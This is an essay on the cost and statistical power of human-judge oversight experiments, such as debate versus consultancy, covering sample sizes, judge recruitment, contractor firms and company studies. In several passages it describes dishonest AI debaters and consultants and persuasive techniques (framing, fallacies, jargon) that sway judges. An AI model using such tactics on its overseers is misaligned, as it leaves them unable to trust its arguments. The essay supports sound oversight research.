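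The first study, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025), paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on their own open-source software projects. The developers listed their planned tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

Attrition does not seem to explain that surprising slowdown. Developers left seven tasks unfinished where AI was forbidden and six where it was allowed. Among developers who finished every task where AI was forbidden, the slowdown was larger, at 42%. The researchers also stopped collecting work from three people. Two were working on software projects that paused development, which has no obvious connection with AI. The third had repeatedly cheated by using AI when it was forbidden. Removing people for that is more likely to bias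 the results, since AI may greatly help those who can't resist using it. The remaining developers also used AI in three of the 54 screen recordings checked from tasks where it was forbidden, at least once apparently by accident.

The second study began in August 2025 and ran into much more trouble. METR (2026) recruited 57 developers, including ten from the first study, and paid them $50 an hour. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks because they feared having to do them without AI. Some were also less likely to finish a task after learning they could not use AI for it, and one developer finished none of those tasks.

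These losses affect the results differently depending on whether they happen before or after random assignment. When developers refuse to join or hold back tasks before assignment, the comparison between the remaining tasks is still fair, but it no longer describes developers' work as a whole. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI, and AI would halve the time for four of them and make no difference to the rest. The average saving is 20%. If the developer keeps those four out of the study, the measured saving is zero. Abandoning a task after assignment is worse, because the tasks completed without AI are then no longer comparable with those completed with it.

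Returning developers took 18% less time with AI (95% confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the real speed-up is probably larger, but describes the data as only very weak evidence of its size. It thinks the refusals were mainly due to developers' higher expectations of AI, but accepts that cutting the pay rate from $150 to $50 probably contributed. A study that assigned the two rates at random could have separated these effects.

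Judges in oversight experiments have less reason than METR's developers to refuse to work without AI. The developers were working on software they cared about, so every task without AI delayed their own projects, whereas a member of the public who judges a story for 15 minutes gives up almost nothing. Refusals are more likely among specialists who do long tasks unaided, such as programmers reviewing code or lawyers researching a case, especially if they use AI for the same work every day.

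*Confirmation bias* recruited ten freelancers who answered all 48 questions using only web searches. They averaged 73%, about the same as the people who saw GPT-4's answers. Their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and two of them beat all 106 participants in the main experiment. But the researchers added this group separately and did not assign people to it at random, so the similar average might mean that GPT-4's answers were no help, or that these ten were unusually good at research.

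METR is considering shorter and more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, and may give developers fixed tasks instead of letting them choose. Oversight studies normally use fixed questions, so judges can't hold back the ones they would rather do with AI. But judges can still decline to join, or leave when they learn which group they are in. METR's other idea, assigning each developer to work either always or never with AI, would make refusals more likely and reduce the study's statistical power. An oversight team that needs an unassisted group could lose fewer judges by asking every candidate to agree to work either with or without AI before assigning anyone, and by paying the unassisted judges more if their work takes longer.

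## How many judgments does a budget buy, and what can they show?

In the NYU study, debate judges were right 84% of the time and consultancy judges 74%. A new study would need about 260 judgments under each protocol to have a good chance of detecting a gap like that. If people do all the arguing as well as the judging, their time would cost $36,400 at $35 an hour, and other expenses would more than double the total.

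### Statistical power

Even if two protocols are equally good, one will usually score a little higher by luck, so a study needs enough judgments to distinguish a real difference from chance. Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers conventionally aim for 80% power and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect. These targets imply that a false alarm is about four times as serious as missing a real effect, a ratio that the psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested as a default for behavioural research.

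Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give a simple formula for comparing two proportions:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *n* is the number of judgments in each condition, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the expected accuracies. The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.842 from the 80% power. For 74% and 84%, the square bracket is 0.74 × 0.26 + 0.84 × 0.16 = 0.3268. Multiplying by 7.85 and dividing by 0.10² gives 257. *Statistical primer* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018) has a slightly more careful formula that gives 260, the figure used below.

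Michael and colleagues had 154 human debates and 96 human consultancies. If the true gap is ten points, a study of that size has about 49% power, so an exact repeat would be slightly more likely to miss the gap than to detect it. Naqvi and colleagues warn that calculating a study's power from its own result adds no information about that result beyond the p-value, so the 49% is useful only for planning the next study.

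The NYU percentages correspond to 130 correct judgments out of 154 and 71 out of 96. With one fewer correct debate judgment, the p-value would have been about 0.06 instead of 0.04. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from roughly zero to 21 percentage points.

Low power also exaggerates the effects a study finds. With groups of 154 and 96, a gap has to be about ten points to be significant. If the true accuracies were 82% and 76%, a study of this size would find a significant benefit about one time in five, and each time it would overstate the six-point gap by at least four points. Naqvi and colleagues therefore recommend treating published effects as upper bounds and, if only individual studies are available, planning around the lower end of the confidence interval. Here the lower end is about zero, so no sample would be large enough to detect it.

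A better starting point is the smallest gap that would matter in practice. Raising accuracy from 80% to 85% removes a quarter of the errors, which seems worth detecting. Detecting it takes about 905 judgments per condition. Halving the gap normally quadruples the number of judgments needed, but here the number rises only about 3.5 times because right-or-wrong results vary less as accuracy approaches 100%.

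Some aims need larger samples even when the gap is ten points. Measuring that gap to within five points either way takes about 500 judgments per condition. A study with four conditions has six pairs of conditions, and a standard correction for testing all six raises the requirement from 260 to about 400. A comparison with a known figure needs fewer judgments because it involves only one group, which is partly why *Confirmation bias* could plan for 85% power with 192 people.

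Carro and colleagues report a result that a small group of judges cannot settle. In one experiment, 89 judges read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a different claim on the same topic. Accuracy rose from 50.6% (45 correct answers) before the debate to 58.4% (52 correct) afterwards. The paper describes this as a benefit that transfers to related subtopics, but reports a p-value of 1.0, presumably after correcting for multiple comparisons. The result is compatible with either a useful benefit or none. Detecting a difference between those accuracies in two separate groups would require about 625 people per group for 80% power. Testing the same people before and after can reduce that number, depending on how many change their answers in each direction.

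### Twenty judgments from one person

The formula assumes that every judgment is independent, but judgments by the same person are correlated because careful judges tend to be right more often than careless ones. Twenty judgments from one person therefore give less information about judges in general than one judgment from each of twenty people.

Statisticians measure this resemblance with the intraclass correlation, ρ. For judgments, it is the share of the variation in right and wrong answers that comes from differences between judges. If each judge makes *m* judgments, all under one protocol, the required sample grows by a factor called the design effect:

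design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

With 20 judgments per judge and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, which raises the required number of judgments per condition from 260 to 507. Without that increase, 260 judgments from 13 people are equivalent to only about 133 independent ones.

Each additional judgment from the same judge adds less information than the one before. At ρ = 0.05, 20 judgments from one judge are worth about 10 independent ones, 100 are worth about 17, and no number is worth more than 20.

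Nobody knows ρ before a study starts, but Michael and colleagues estimated how much their judges differed in skill. Their estimates convert to a ρ of about 0.03 for human debates and 0.09 for human consultancies, so 0.05 is a reasonable middle value. According to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, most intraclass correlations fall between 0 and 0.20. At a ρ of 0.20, the design effect would be 4.8, and each condition would need 1,248 judgments.

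The loss is smaller when each person makes fewer judgments. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, participants judged an average of 8.8 debates and 6.6 consultancies. At ρ = 0.05, the 448 debates would be equivalent to about 320 independent judgments and the 448 consultancies to about 350.

Studies that use people to rate AI output have the same problem. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) compared analyses that track each rater's behaviour across items with one that does not. Tracking this behaviour increased the budget needed for a significant result. The best number of raters rose from 40 to 100 in one dataset and from 9 to 20 in another.

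### Using every judge in both conditions

Much of this loss disappears if each judge works under both protocols, because a strong judge then raises accuracy in both debate and consultancy, and the gap between them stays about the same.

Medical researchers use this design when they have few hospitals to work with. Each hospital gives one treatment for a period and then switches to the other. Arnup, McKenzie and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the cluster randomised crossover design*, give its design effect as:

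design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ − *m*η

In an oversight study, judges take the place of hospitals and judgments take the place of patients. *m* is the number of judgments each person makes under each protocol, and η is the correlation between one person's judgments under different protocols. η equals ρ if people who are good at judging debates are equally good at judging consultancies. If skill at one is unrelated to skill at the other, η is zero and having judges switch protocols brings no benefit.

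Estimates of η are rare. Arnup and colleagues report that other researchers have suggested setting it at half of ρ or at 0.8 of ρ. The table uses both values for judges who make 20 judgments each. Each total in the last three rows includes 40 extra judgments to correct for having few judges.

| Design | Design effect | Total judgments | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judgment per person | 1.00 | 520 | 520 |
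| 20 per judge, all under one protocol | 1.95 | 1,054 | 54 |
| 10 under each protocol, η = 0.025 | 1.20 | 664 | 34 |
| 10 under each protocol, η = 0.04 | 1.05 | 586 | 30 |

The saving can determine whether a study is possible. In one of Arnup's examples, a trial to shorten stays in intensive care would need 196 units if each gave only one treatment, but 27 if each gave both. Australia and New Zealand have only 37 suitable units. However, if η were 0.010 instead of the estimated 0.032, even the second design would need 77. A debate study is less sensitive to the estimate of η because each judge contributes ten judgments per protocol, whereas each hospital contributes hundreds of patients.

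Mixing the protocols in a random order for each judge, as Khan and colleagues did, stops practice from favouring one protocol.

### Questions are a sample too

Researchers want to know whether debate helps with questions in general, not just the ones they chose. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* makes this point about brain-imaging experiments, which often use only a handful of pictures or words, even though the researchers would never compare groups of just five people. Their choice of pictures or words adds random variation, just as their choice of people does.

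Suppose debate raises accuracy by ten points on average, but the benefit varies across questions with a standard deviation of 20 points. Debate may help a lot when a short quotation settles the question, and may lower accuracy when the wrong answer sounds better. With only ten questions, the estimated average benefit has a standard error of at least 20/√10, or 6.3 points, however many people judge them. This limits the study's power to about 35%. Even with unlimited judges, it would need 32 questions to reach 80% power.

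Using the same questions under both protocols removes the effect of differences in difficulty, but debate still helps more on some questions than on others. Only using more questions can average out that variation.

Michael and colleagues checked whether the choice of question strongly affected their results. If it did, repeated sessions on the same question would mostly end the same way, and results would vary less within questions than overall. Instead, the variance was slightly higher within questions, at 0.15 compared with 0.13 overall in human debates and 0.21 compared with 0.20 in human consultancies. This is mildly reassuring, but each question had only about one and a half sessions on average, so the check could easily have missed a moderate effect. They also analyzed each protocol separately, so the check cannot show whether debate helped more on some questions than others.

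Psychologists who measure reaction times can use many participants and many items. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, recommend at least 1,600 observations per condition, for example 40 participants responding to 40 items. Their figure is for a different kind of measurement and isn't a target for debate studies, but the cost of matching it shows why debate studies are small. At two person-hours per session and $35 an hour, 1,600 debates and 1,600 consultancies would take 6,400 hours and cost $224,000.

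### A cost formula

The cost of a study depends on the number of sessions, the number of people and the price of the questions:

*C* = (1 + *f*) × *w* × [*Nh* + *J*(*s* + *t*)] / (1 − *a*) + *K*

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *w* | Hourly pay | $35 or $100 |
| *N* | Usable sessions in total | 680 |
| *h* | Paid person-hours per session | 2 |
| *J* | Participants who finish | 34 |
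| *s* | Hours of screening per participant | 2 |
| *t* | Hours of training per participant | 8 |
| *a* | Share of the paid work lost to attrition and exclusions | 10% |
| *f* | Platform fee as a share of pay | One third |
| *K* | Answer key | $0 or $30,000 |

The example is a study with human debaters, designed to detect the gap between 74% and 84%. As at NYU, the same people argue and judge. They are either generalists paid $35 an hour to debate short-story questions with published answers, or specialists paid $100 an hour to debate new questions in their own field. A specialist study with lay judges would cost less, because only the debaters would need the higher rate.

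The basic estimate is 520 sessions of two person-hours each, or 1,040 person-hours. With the more cautious value of η, the study needs 34 judges making 20 judgments each, or 680 sessions and 1,360 person-hours.

The screening estimate assumes that researchers give two candidates a paid one-hour trial for every one they accept. The eight hours allowed for training are slightly less than the judges Khan and colleagues trained probably needed. Those judges spent just over a thousand hours on 6,476 judgments, or about nine minutes per judgment. At that speed, the 48 training and filtering questions would take more than seven hours, and the calibration game took another hour or two.

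The 10% loss is also an assumption. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* excluded 31 of 400 judges, or 8%, and the studies of longer work lost between 4% and a third of their participants. Dividing by 0.9 follows the usual advice, also given by Hickey and colleagues, to recruit *n*/(1 − *a*) people to finish with *n*, where *a* is the fraction lost. This calculation assumes that everyone lost has received full pay, which is right for people excluded at the end but overstates the cost of those who leave early.

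No published price for an answer key fits this case. The example assumes 100 new questions, each taking one specialist two hours to write and another specialist one hour to check. At $100 an hour, each question costs $300. The researchers hire these specialists directly and pay no platform fee for them.

| Running total after adding | Hours | At $35 | At $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 independent sessions | 1,040 | $36,400 | $104,000 |
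| 160 sessions because judges repeat | 1,360 | $47,600 | $136,000 |
| Screening | 1,428 | $49,980 | $142,800 |
| Training | 1,700 | $59,500 | $170,000 |
| Attrition and exclusions | 1,889 | $66,100 | $188,900 |
| Platform fee | 1,889 | $88,100 | $251,900 |
| Answer key | – | $88,100 | $281,900 |

The final bill is 2.4 times the basic cost for the story study and 2.7 times for the specialist study. The largest addition is the platform fee. Universities can avoid it by employing participants themselves, as NYU did, but they then have to run a payroll. The totals exclude the researchers' salaries, the software and the pilots.

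Detecting the gap between 80% and 85% with the same design would require 111 judges and 2,220 sessions. At that size, the story study would cost about $288,000 and the specialist study about $852,000.

The formula can also be used to calculate how large an effect a given budget can detect. Each usable session costs about $130 in the story study, with everything included, and about $370 in the specialist study, on top of $30,000 for the answer key. For each budget, the table shows how far debate would have to raise accuracy above 74% for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

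| Budget | Story sessions | Detectable gap | Specialist sessions | Detectable gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | 190 | 18 points | None | – |
| $50,000 | 385 | 13 points | 54 | None |
| $100,000 | 770 | 9 points | 189 | 18 points |
| $250,000 | 1,930 | 6 points | 594 | 11 points |

With $50,000, the specialist study could not reliably detect even a rise from 74% to 100%.

Judgments are much cheaper when AI models write the debates, because only the judges need to be paid. At the pay rates in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, each usable judgment costs between $6.50 and $7.23, including Prolific's academic fee and the cost of excluded judges. The range depends on how many judges earn the bonus. At that price, 520 judgments would cost less than $4,000. There would be no design effect, because each person judged only once. The results would apply to beginners reading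 a fixed transcript for about 15 minutes.

Preparation can remove much of this advantage. Khan and colleagues also used models as debaters, but they paid their judges at least $35,000 in total. That is about $37 for each of the 953 judgments in the final test, although the time spent on an average judgment was worth only about $5.

### More judges, more questions or better judges?

*How Many Participants?* simulated reaction-time experiments using data from over 400 people who had each made about 4,000 responses. For a fixed total number of responses, statistical power was usually highest when many people contributed a few responses each.

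A new participant in a reaction-time study costs very little to set up. In the debate example, each new judge takes ten hours of screening and training before a single usable session. Suppose this set-up costs *S* and each session costs *c*. If every judge works under one protocol, the cheapest number of judgments per judge is:

√[(*S*/*c*) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

With ten hours of set-up, two-hour sessions and ρ = 0.05, the best number of sessions per judge is about 10. If judges work under both protocols, it rises to between 19 and 20, because repeated judgments lose less of their value. For a 15-minute task with a five-minute tutorial, it is only two or three. A study with cheap, simple sessions should therefore recruit many people and give each only a few sessions, while a study that spends days preparing its judges should keep them for about 20.

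Adding questions can be better value than adding sessions, even when specialists have to write the questions. If the benefit of debate varies between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points, as in the earlier example, using only 100 questions would reduce the specialist study's power from 80% to about 73%. Restoring it would cost $48,000 if the researchers added 160 questions and kept the same number of sessions, or $67,000 if they kept the original 100 questions and added about 180 sessions. For the story study, more questions cost almost nothing until the unseen stories run out.

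Better judges could save the most money if they widen the gap between debate and consultancy accuracy. If training raised debate accuracy to 90% and left consultancy at 74%, the study would need 90 judgments per condition instead of 260. The mistakes that Michael and colleagues recorded make a wider gap plausible. Judges overlooked a clear argument in 38% of the wrong debate judgments but only 20% of the wrong consultancy judgments. In 52% of the wrong consultancy judgments, they couldn't get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, which is probably harder to fix with practice.

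The selected and trained judges in the study by Khan and colleagues were more accurate under both protocols, at 88% in debates and 78% in consultancies, but the gap was still ten points. The comparison is loose because those judges heard AI debaters instead of human ones. At those accuracies, a study needs about 220 judgments per condition, 40 fewer than before. In the worked example, this would save 96 sessions, or 192 hours, but the training takes 272 hours, so the gain in statistical power alone does not justify it. A better reason to train judges is that the people who supervise advanced AI systems will presumably have had some practice.

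## What can frontier AI companies buy that academic groups cannot?

The specialist study in the worked example would cost about $282,000, roughly what Mercor paid its contractors every three hours in the first half of 2026. Most of Mercor's revenue comes from AI companies, so they can afford expert work on a scale that no university group can match. Whether they spend much of this money on oversight experiments is less clear. For a fact-checking study with hundreds of human raters, Google DeepMind recruited from Prolific, which a psychology department could also use.

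### How a company orders expert work

An AI company that wants lawyers or chemists can leave the hiring to a contractor firm, which finds the people, supervises them and pays them. Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Handshake all sell some version of this service. Two accounts describe Mercor's in detail. One is Michael Kim's *Mercor* (2026), a company profile for the investment firm Contrary. The other is Josh Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), an investigation for The Verge and New York Magazine that draws on interviews with more than 30 data workers. A typical project runs roughly like this:

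1. Mercor gives the project a codename and advertises for people with the right background.
2. An AI voice agent interviews each candidate on video for 20 minutes about their CV and their field. Some roles also require a written exercise. Candidates can retake the interview up to three times, and a pass counts towards later projects that need the same skills.
3. Successful candidates prove their identity, undergo a background check and sign agreements on confidentiality and ownership of the work. They may also have to install software that monitors their computer.
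4. Managers add them to a chat channel and release tasks. Some workers write requests for a model, with a checklist for marking the response. Others review the checklists or use them to grade the model's answers.
5. Mercor pays the contractors, mostly by the hour, and bills the client at a higher rate.

Kim gives average pay of $85 an hour and a mark-up of about 35%, which would make the client's price about $115. But the mark-up figure dates from early 2024. Mercor now pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to a more recent financial document reported by The Information and summarised by the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi (2026). An hour at $85 would therefore cost the client about $128, a mark-up of 50%. Prolific charges companies 43% and universities 33%, but Mercor's clients also get vetting and day-to-day management.

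Once people have passed the vetting, a team can start almost immediately. Katya, one of the workers Dzieza interviewed, received an offer at 6:30 on a Sunday evening, joined an onboarding call 45 minutes later, and worked into the night. The offer for her first project had come a few weeks after her interview, and hundreds of people were already working on it when she joined. A Mercor project for Meta had about 5,000. By comparison, Khan and colleagues spent two weeks training and filtering 30 judges, and the team that emailed scientists individually needed about seven months to recruit 45. An oversight experiment with Mercor's workers would still need time to train them to judge debates.

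Companies can commission new material as well as hire judges. In what Mercor calls world-building, a team of lawyers, bankers or consultants pretends to work for an invented business, such as a mining company deciding whether to enter the data-centre business, and writes a hundred or more documents for it. Another team then uses the documents to write tasks that a model fails. A judge could not have read these documents before or found the answers online, so this method could ease the shortage of unseen questions that limited the short-story experiments.

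A test like APEX, which Mercor built to measure how well AI models do professional work, would be expensive to develop. About 100 experts helped develop the first version, which had 200 tasks with an average of 29 marking criteria each. Each task would take a professional one to eight hours, so doing every task once would take 200 to 1,600 hours and cost $17,000 to $136,000 at Mercor's average pay. Writing the tasks and criteria would cost extra.

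### Pool sizes and daily pay

Contractor firms advertise very large pools of experts, but they count different things. Foody (2026), Mercor's chief executive, claims in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the firm has more than five million experts, while Dzieza reports that about 30,000 people work on its platform each week. The table takes Mercor's revenue figure from Zhidongxi and the other figures from Dzieza, Kim, and Hornstein and Weinberg.

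| Firm | Advertised pool | Who it includes | Reported revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | Over 5 million | Experts in its network, about 30,000 active each week | $614 million in the first half of 2026 |
| Surge AI | About 1 million | Annotators in its network | $1.2 billion in 2024 |
| Scale AI | Over 700,000 | Graduates, by the firm's own count | About $870 million in 2024 |
| Handshake | 18 million | Students and alumni on its careers site | Nearly $1 billion a year from AI training |

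Mercor's revenue gives a rough check on the size of its pool. Two-thirds of $614 million is about $409 million, which would buy about 185,000 hours of work a week at $85 an hour. That is about six hours each for 30,000 people, or about two minutes each for five million. The larger number therefore counts people Mercor could contact, and is a poor guide to how many suitable specialists would accept a job this week.

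News reports often repeat that Mercor pays its contractors $2 million a day, a figure Moneywise's *'Workers are treated like cattle'* credits to Bloomberg. Kim's profile and Slashdot's summary of another Bloomberg article give an earlier figure of $1.5 million, from autumn 2025. Paid every day, $1.5 million would total $548 million a year, more than the $450 million a year Mercor was then taking in. The figure makes more sense if it covers only working days, for a total of about $390 million a year.

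The 2026 financial document is a better basis for an estimate. Payments of $409 million over six months average about $2.3 million per calendar day. By June, Mercor's annualized revenue had reached $2 billion, which implies about $3.7 million a day for contractors. The $2 million figure is believable for early 2026 but was probably out of date by the summer.

Estimates for the whole industry are weaker. Online Journalism Awards' *the invisible labor of ai*, an awards entry for Dzieza's reporting, mentions an estimated cost of $10 billion a year for data and workers. The wording could refer to Mercor alone, but $10 billion is several times Mercor's revenue. The most recent figures for the four firms in the table add up to about $5 billion a year, although some are from 2024 and others from 2026. A total of $10 billion for all suppliers is possible, but the entry doesn't explain where the estimate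 comes from.

### Training data and oversight experiments

About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that build AI models. They mainly buy material for training and testing those models. Kim also reports that Anthropic's leaders discussed spending more than $1 billion in 2026 on simulated workplaces where models can practise tasks. Companies seldom disclose what they spend on testing human oversight, and none of these figures measures it.

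A lawyer who grades a model's contract review for training does much the same job as a judge in an oversight experiment. But an experiment also needs a reliable answer that the judge can't see, and usually a comparison group that works in a different way. Without these, a company can collect millions of expert opinions and still not know how often its experts are wrong, or whether debate would have helped them. It could find out inexpensively by adding a hidden answer key to a small part of its routine grading, and some companies may already do this internally.

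### What the companies' experiments found

Anthropic's best-known contribution is the 2022 sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues. Participants chatted with an unreliable language model while answering exam questions in many subjects and questions about stories they didn't have time to read in full. They did better than the model alone and better than people without it. The result was encouraging for such a simple technique, in which participants could only talk to the model and decide what to believe.

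In OpenAI's *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), people who read a model's critiques of summaries found flaws they would otherwise have missed. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) applied the idea to code. OpenAI paid contractors to insert bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe them, which produced both the test material and its answer key. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred the AI critic's comments to a human's in 63% of comparisons.

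Jain and colleagues note that, in the same study, the critic outperformed individual people, but a person working with it did no better than the critic alone. The human-critic teams did report fewer imaginary bugs, which matters if somebody has to investigate every report.

Jain and colleagues ran the Google DeepMind study, which tested whether people could still improve on an AI system that was more accurate than they were. The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini, Google's AI model, was accurate. The AI fact-checker divided each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that agreed as a measure of confidence.

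For the first experiment, 475 people on Prolific checked the sentences without AI help. The researchers then accepted the AI's verdict where its confidence was above 62% and used the majority human verdict for the other 280 sentences. On those 280, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%.

| Who decided | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| Individual human raters, on average | 75.1% |
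| Majority of human raters | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise the human majority | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

The 75.1% slightly understates what the raters knew, because the researchers counted "can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer. But even the raters' majority verdict was much less accurate than the AI's, so people helped only because the researchers sent them the right sentences.

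Jain and colleagues also tried ten versions of an AI assistant, each with a separate group of raters. Search results and quotations helped raters without making them too trusting. When the assistant also showed its verdict and confidence, raters relied on it too much. As raters gained practice, even search results and quotations alone stopped helping, and the versions that showed verdicts became harmful. A study that used each rater only once would have found the initial benefit but not that it disappeared with practice.

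A university could have afforded the first experiment, which took about 800 hours of rating. At Prolific's recommended rate of $12 an hour, that would cost a company about $13,700, including the fee. Mercor paid its contractors that much about every nine minutes. The researchers could also pay for more ratings than they used. Participants made about 20,000, and the analysis used roughly half, because the researchers limited how many counted from each person to allow for differences in speed.

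The later experiments would have been harder to copy. They required a specially trained fact-checker and many more raters, some of whom had to return. The researchers also launched all the studies in each round at the same time, so changes in the participant pool could not easily favour one version. By contrast, the NYU debate team had to add its conditions months apart.

None of these experiments relied on a private pool of experts. Microsoft's 2026 study of company briefings, which tested writing rather than oversight, also used an outside panel. The published experiments are therefore a poor guide to what the companies could do with their contractor budgets, such as hiring a hundred chemists to judge chemistry debates for a month.

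### What a university can do with $2,700

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, by a team at Brown University, shows how much a small budget can buy. Its 400 submissions cost $1,800 in basic pay. Even if every judge had earned the 50-cent bonus, the total would have been $2,667, including Prolific's academic fee.

The researchers used language models to write 68 debates about four detective stories. Four debates were ordinary. In the other 64, one side used one of four persuasive techniques: it brought up information early to frame the rest of the case, argued with logical fallacies, added needless jargon, or made its case longer. The researchers tested each technique both for the side accusing the real culprit and for the side accusing an innocent suspect. On average, the techniques moved judges 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval: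 2.9 to 14.2).

This is a useful warning for anyone who hopes that honest debaters will usually win. But the researchers tested the debates on six language models before recruiting people, and rewrote any that failed to sway at least one model. The 8.6 points therefore come from techniques that had already worked on a model, and ordinary examples of jargon or padding might affect people less.

The small sample matters most for the individual techniques. The researchers planned for only five judges per manipulated debate. The estimated effects ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant by itself. The estimate for early framing was 9.2 points, with an interval from −2.4 to 20.4. A study with an 80% chance of detecting an effect that large would need about three times as many judges and cost about $8,000, before any correction for testing four techniques. It would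 still cover only four stories, so the researchers would also need to write new debates.

A few thousand dollars does not buy much if the judges have to meet special requirements. The COVID-19 debate study spent nearly $2,000 on screening alone.

### Research grants

Grants for academics range from very small sums to enough for a specialist study. The University of Amsterdam's scheme for psychologists offered about €1,000 in participant payments. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, launched its Alignment Project in 2025 with grants of £50,000 to £1 million.

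Private funders have offered similar amounts. OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants, announced in December 2023, were worth $100,000 to $2 million each and were open to academic groups. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) said it expected to spend about $40 million on technical AI safety research. Researchers who wanted to run experiments with human judges had to compete for this money with those working on other approaches to AI safety.

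At $1.25 to the pound, the smallest Alignment Project grant is worth $62,500, which would not cover the $88,100 story study in the worked example. The largest would cover the specialist study more than four times. But a university that spent a whole $282,000 grant on that study would have nothing left to pay the people running it. Salaries can easily use up half a grant, and many universities also charge overheads.

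The contractor firms may have little interest in academic customers. Former managers told Dzieza that these firms compete for contracts worth at least $10 million from about half a dozen AI companies. The story study would be worth less than 1% of such a contract. Smaller suppliers may be more approachable. Khan and colleagues, for example, hired through Pareto.

### The drawbacks of a contractor pool

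**Secrecy makes the work hard to check.** Mercor's workers usually know their customer only as "the client". If they discover its name, their contract forbids them to tell anyone, even colleagues, and they can describe their work only in general terms. This may help an experiment by discouraging judges from sharing answers, but it also prevents them from telling outsiders that the instructions were confusing or that everyone was guessing. A university ethics committee would probably object, because participants normally have a right to know who is studying them and why.

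Contractors can also expose other firms' secrets, since many have jobs at those firms and may draw on what they know from them. According to Slashdot, Foody acknowledged that the volume of submitted work could put trade secrets at risk.

**Time pressure can lower quality.** Firms forbid contractors to use AI because clients are paying for human expertise, and they use monitoring software partly to enforce this rule. One retail specialist told Dzieza that the target time for each task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She switched the software off and asked chatbots to help her write questions that an AI model would fail. A judge under the same pressure could ask a chatbot who had won a debate.

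The recorded hours can also be wrong. Chris, a television writer, stopped the clock while he read instructions and worked unpaid when he exceeded the target time. If judges did this in an oversight study, the researchers would underestimate how long a judgment takes and what it should cost.

Chris also saw colleagues admit in the chat channel that a difficult task had taken them too long, and the next day they were gone. Debates take longer to read than a single answer, so a strict time limit in an experiment might remove more of the careful judges from the debate group.

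Dzieza's interviews can't show how common these problems are, because people with complaints may be more willing to talk to a journalist. But nearly all the Mercor workers he interviewed described rising demands and falling pay, so a company running a long study should at least keep the terms the same throughout.

**Disputes can interrupt a project.** In November 2025, Mercor ended the Meta project, on which thousands of people were labelling Instagram videos for $21 an hour. It invited them to a new project at $16, which workers found was the same job. VnExpress' *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* reports Foody's response that Mercor had made clear the first project was temporary, and a spokesperson's statement that the workers' claims are inaccurate. Even if the contracts allowed the change, a 24% pay cut halfway through an experiment would make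 it hard to compare judgments from before and after the cut.

Workers also filed a class action in California in October 2025, accusing Mercor and OpenAI of treating employees as independent contractors and failing to pay overtime. If the workers win, Mercor may have to pay for overtime and benefits, and it would probably pass some of that cost on to clients. It might also find it harder to assemble and dismiss large teams at a few hours' notice.

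**A firm that vets people thoroughly holds more personal data that attackers can steal.** Attackers broke into Mercor's systems in March 2026. Breaking Even This Week, a newsletter that follows this kind of work, reported that they entered through LiteLLM, a software tool for connecting to AI models, and took four terabytes of data. The stolen data included source code and personal information, and the breach affected more than 40,000 people. Contractors filed five lawsuits in the first week of April.

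Meta suspended its work with Mercor after the breach and had not resumed it by July, according to Zhidongxi. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) treats Meta's business as lost. Investors nevertheless valued Mercor at $20 billion in November.

Customers can also leave a supplier for reasons unrelated to its workers. When Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in June 2025, OpenAI and Google stopped using the firm because it was now tied to a competitor. A company that relies on one supplier's trained judges for a study could lose them all at once. Academics who recruit through Prolific are less exposed to this risk.

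### Money, staff time or access to models?

For experiments with lay judges, staff time is probably the tightest limit. The NYU team's 154 human debates took about 310 person-hours, which would cost less than $11,000 at $35 an hour. But the project took nearly a year, and a researcher's salary for that year would be several times the judges' pay. The Brown team's $2,667 was also a small expense compared with the work of preparing 68 debates.

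Researchers can save some of this time by paying a contractor firm to handle recruitment, contracts and payroll, which is much of what the firm's mark-up pays for. They still have to set the rules of a debate and notice if the dishonest debater keeps revealing that it is dishonest. Companies face this limit too, because their oversight researchers need engineers who could otherwise be improving the next model. That may help explain why firms that can afford thousands of experts have published experiments with Prolific raters.

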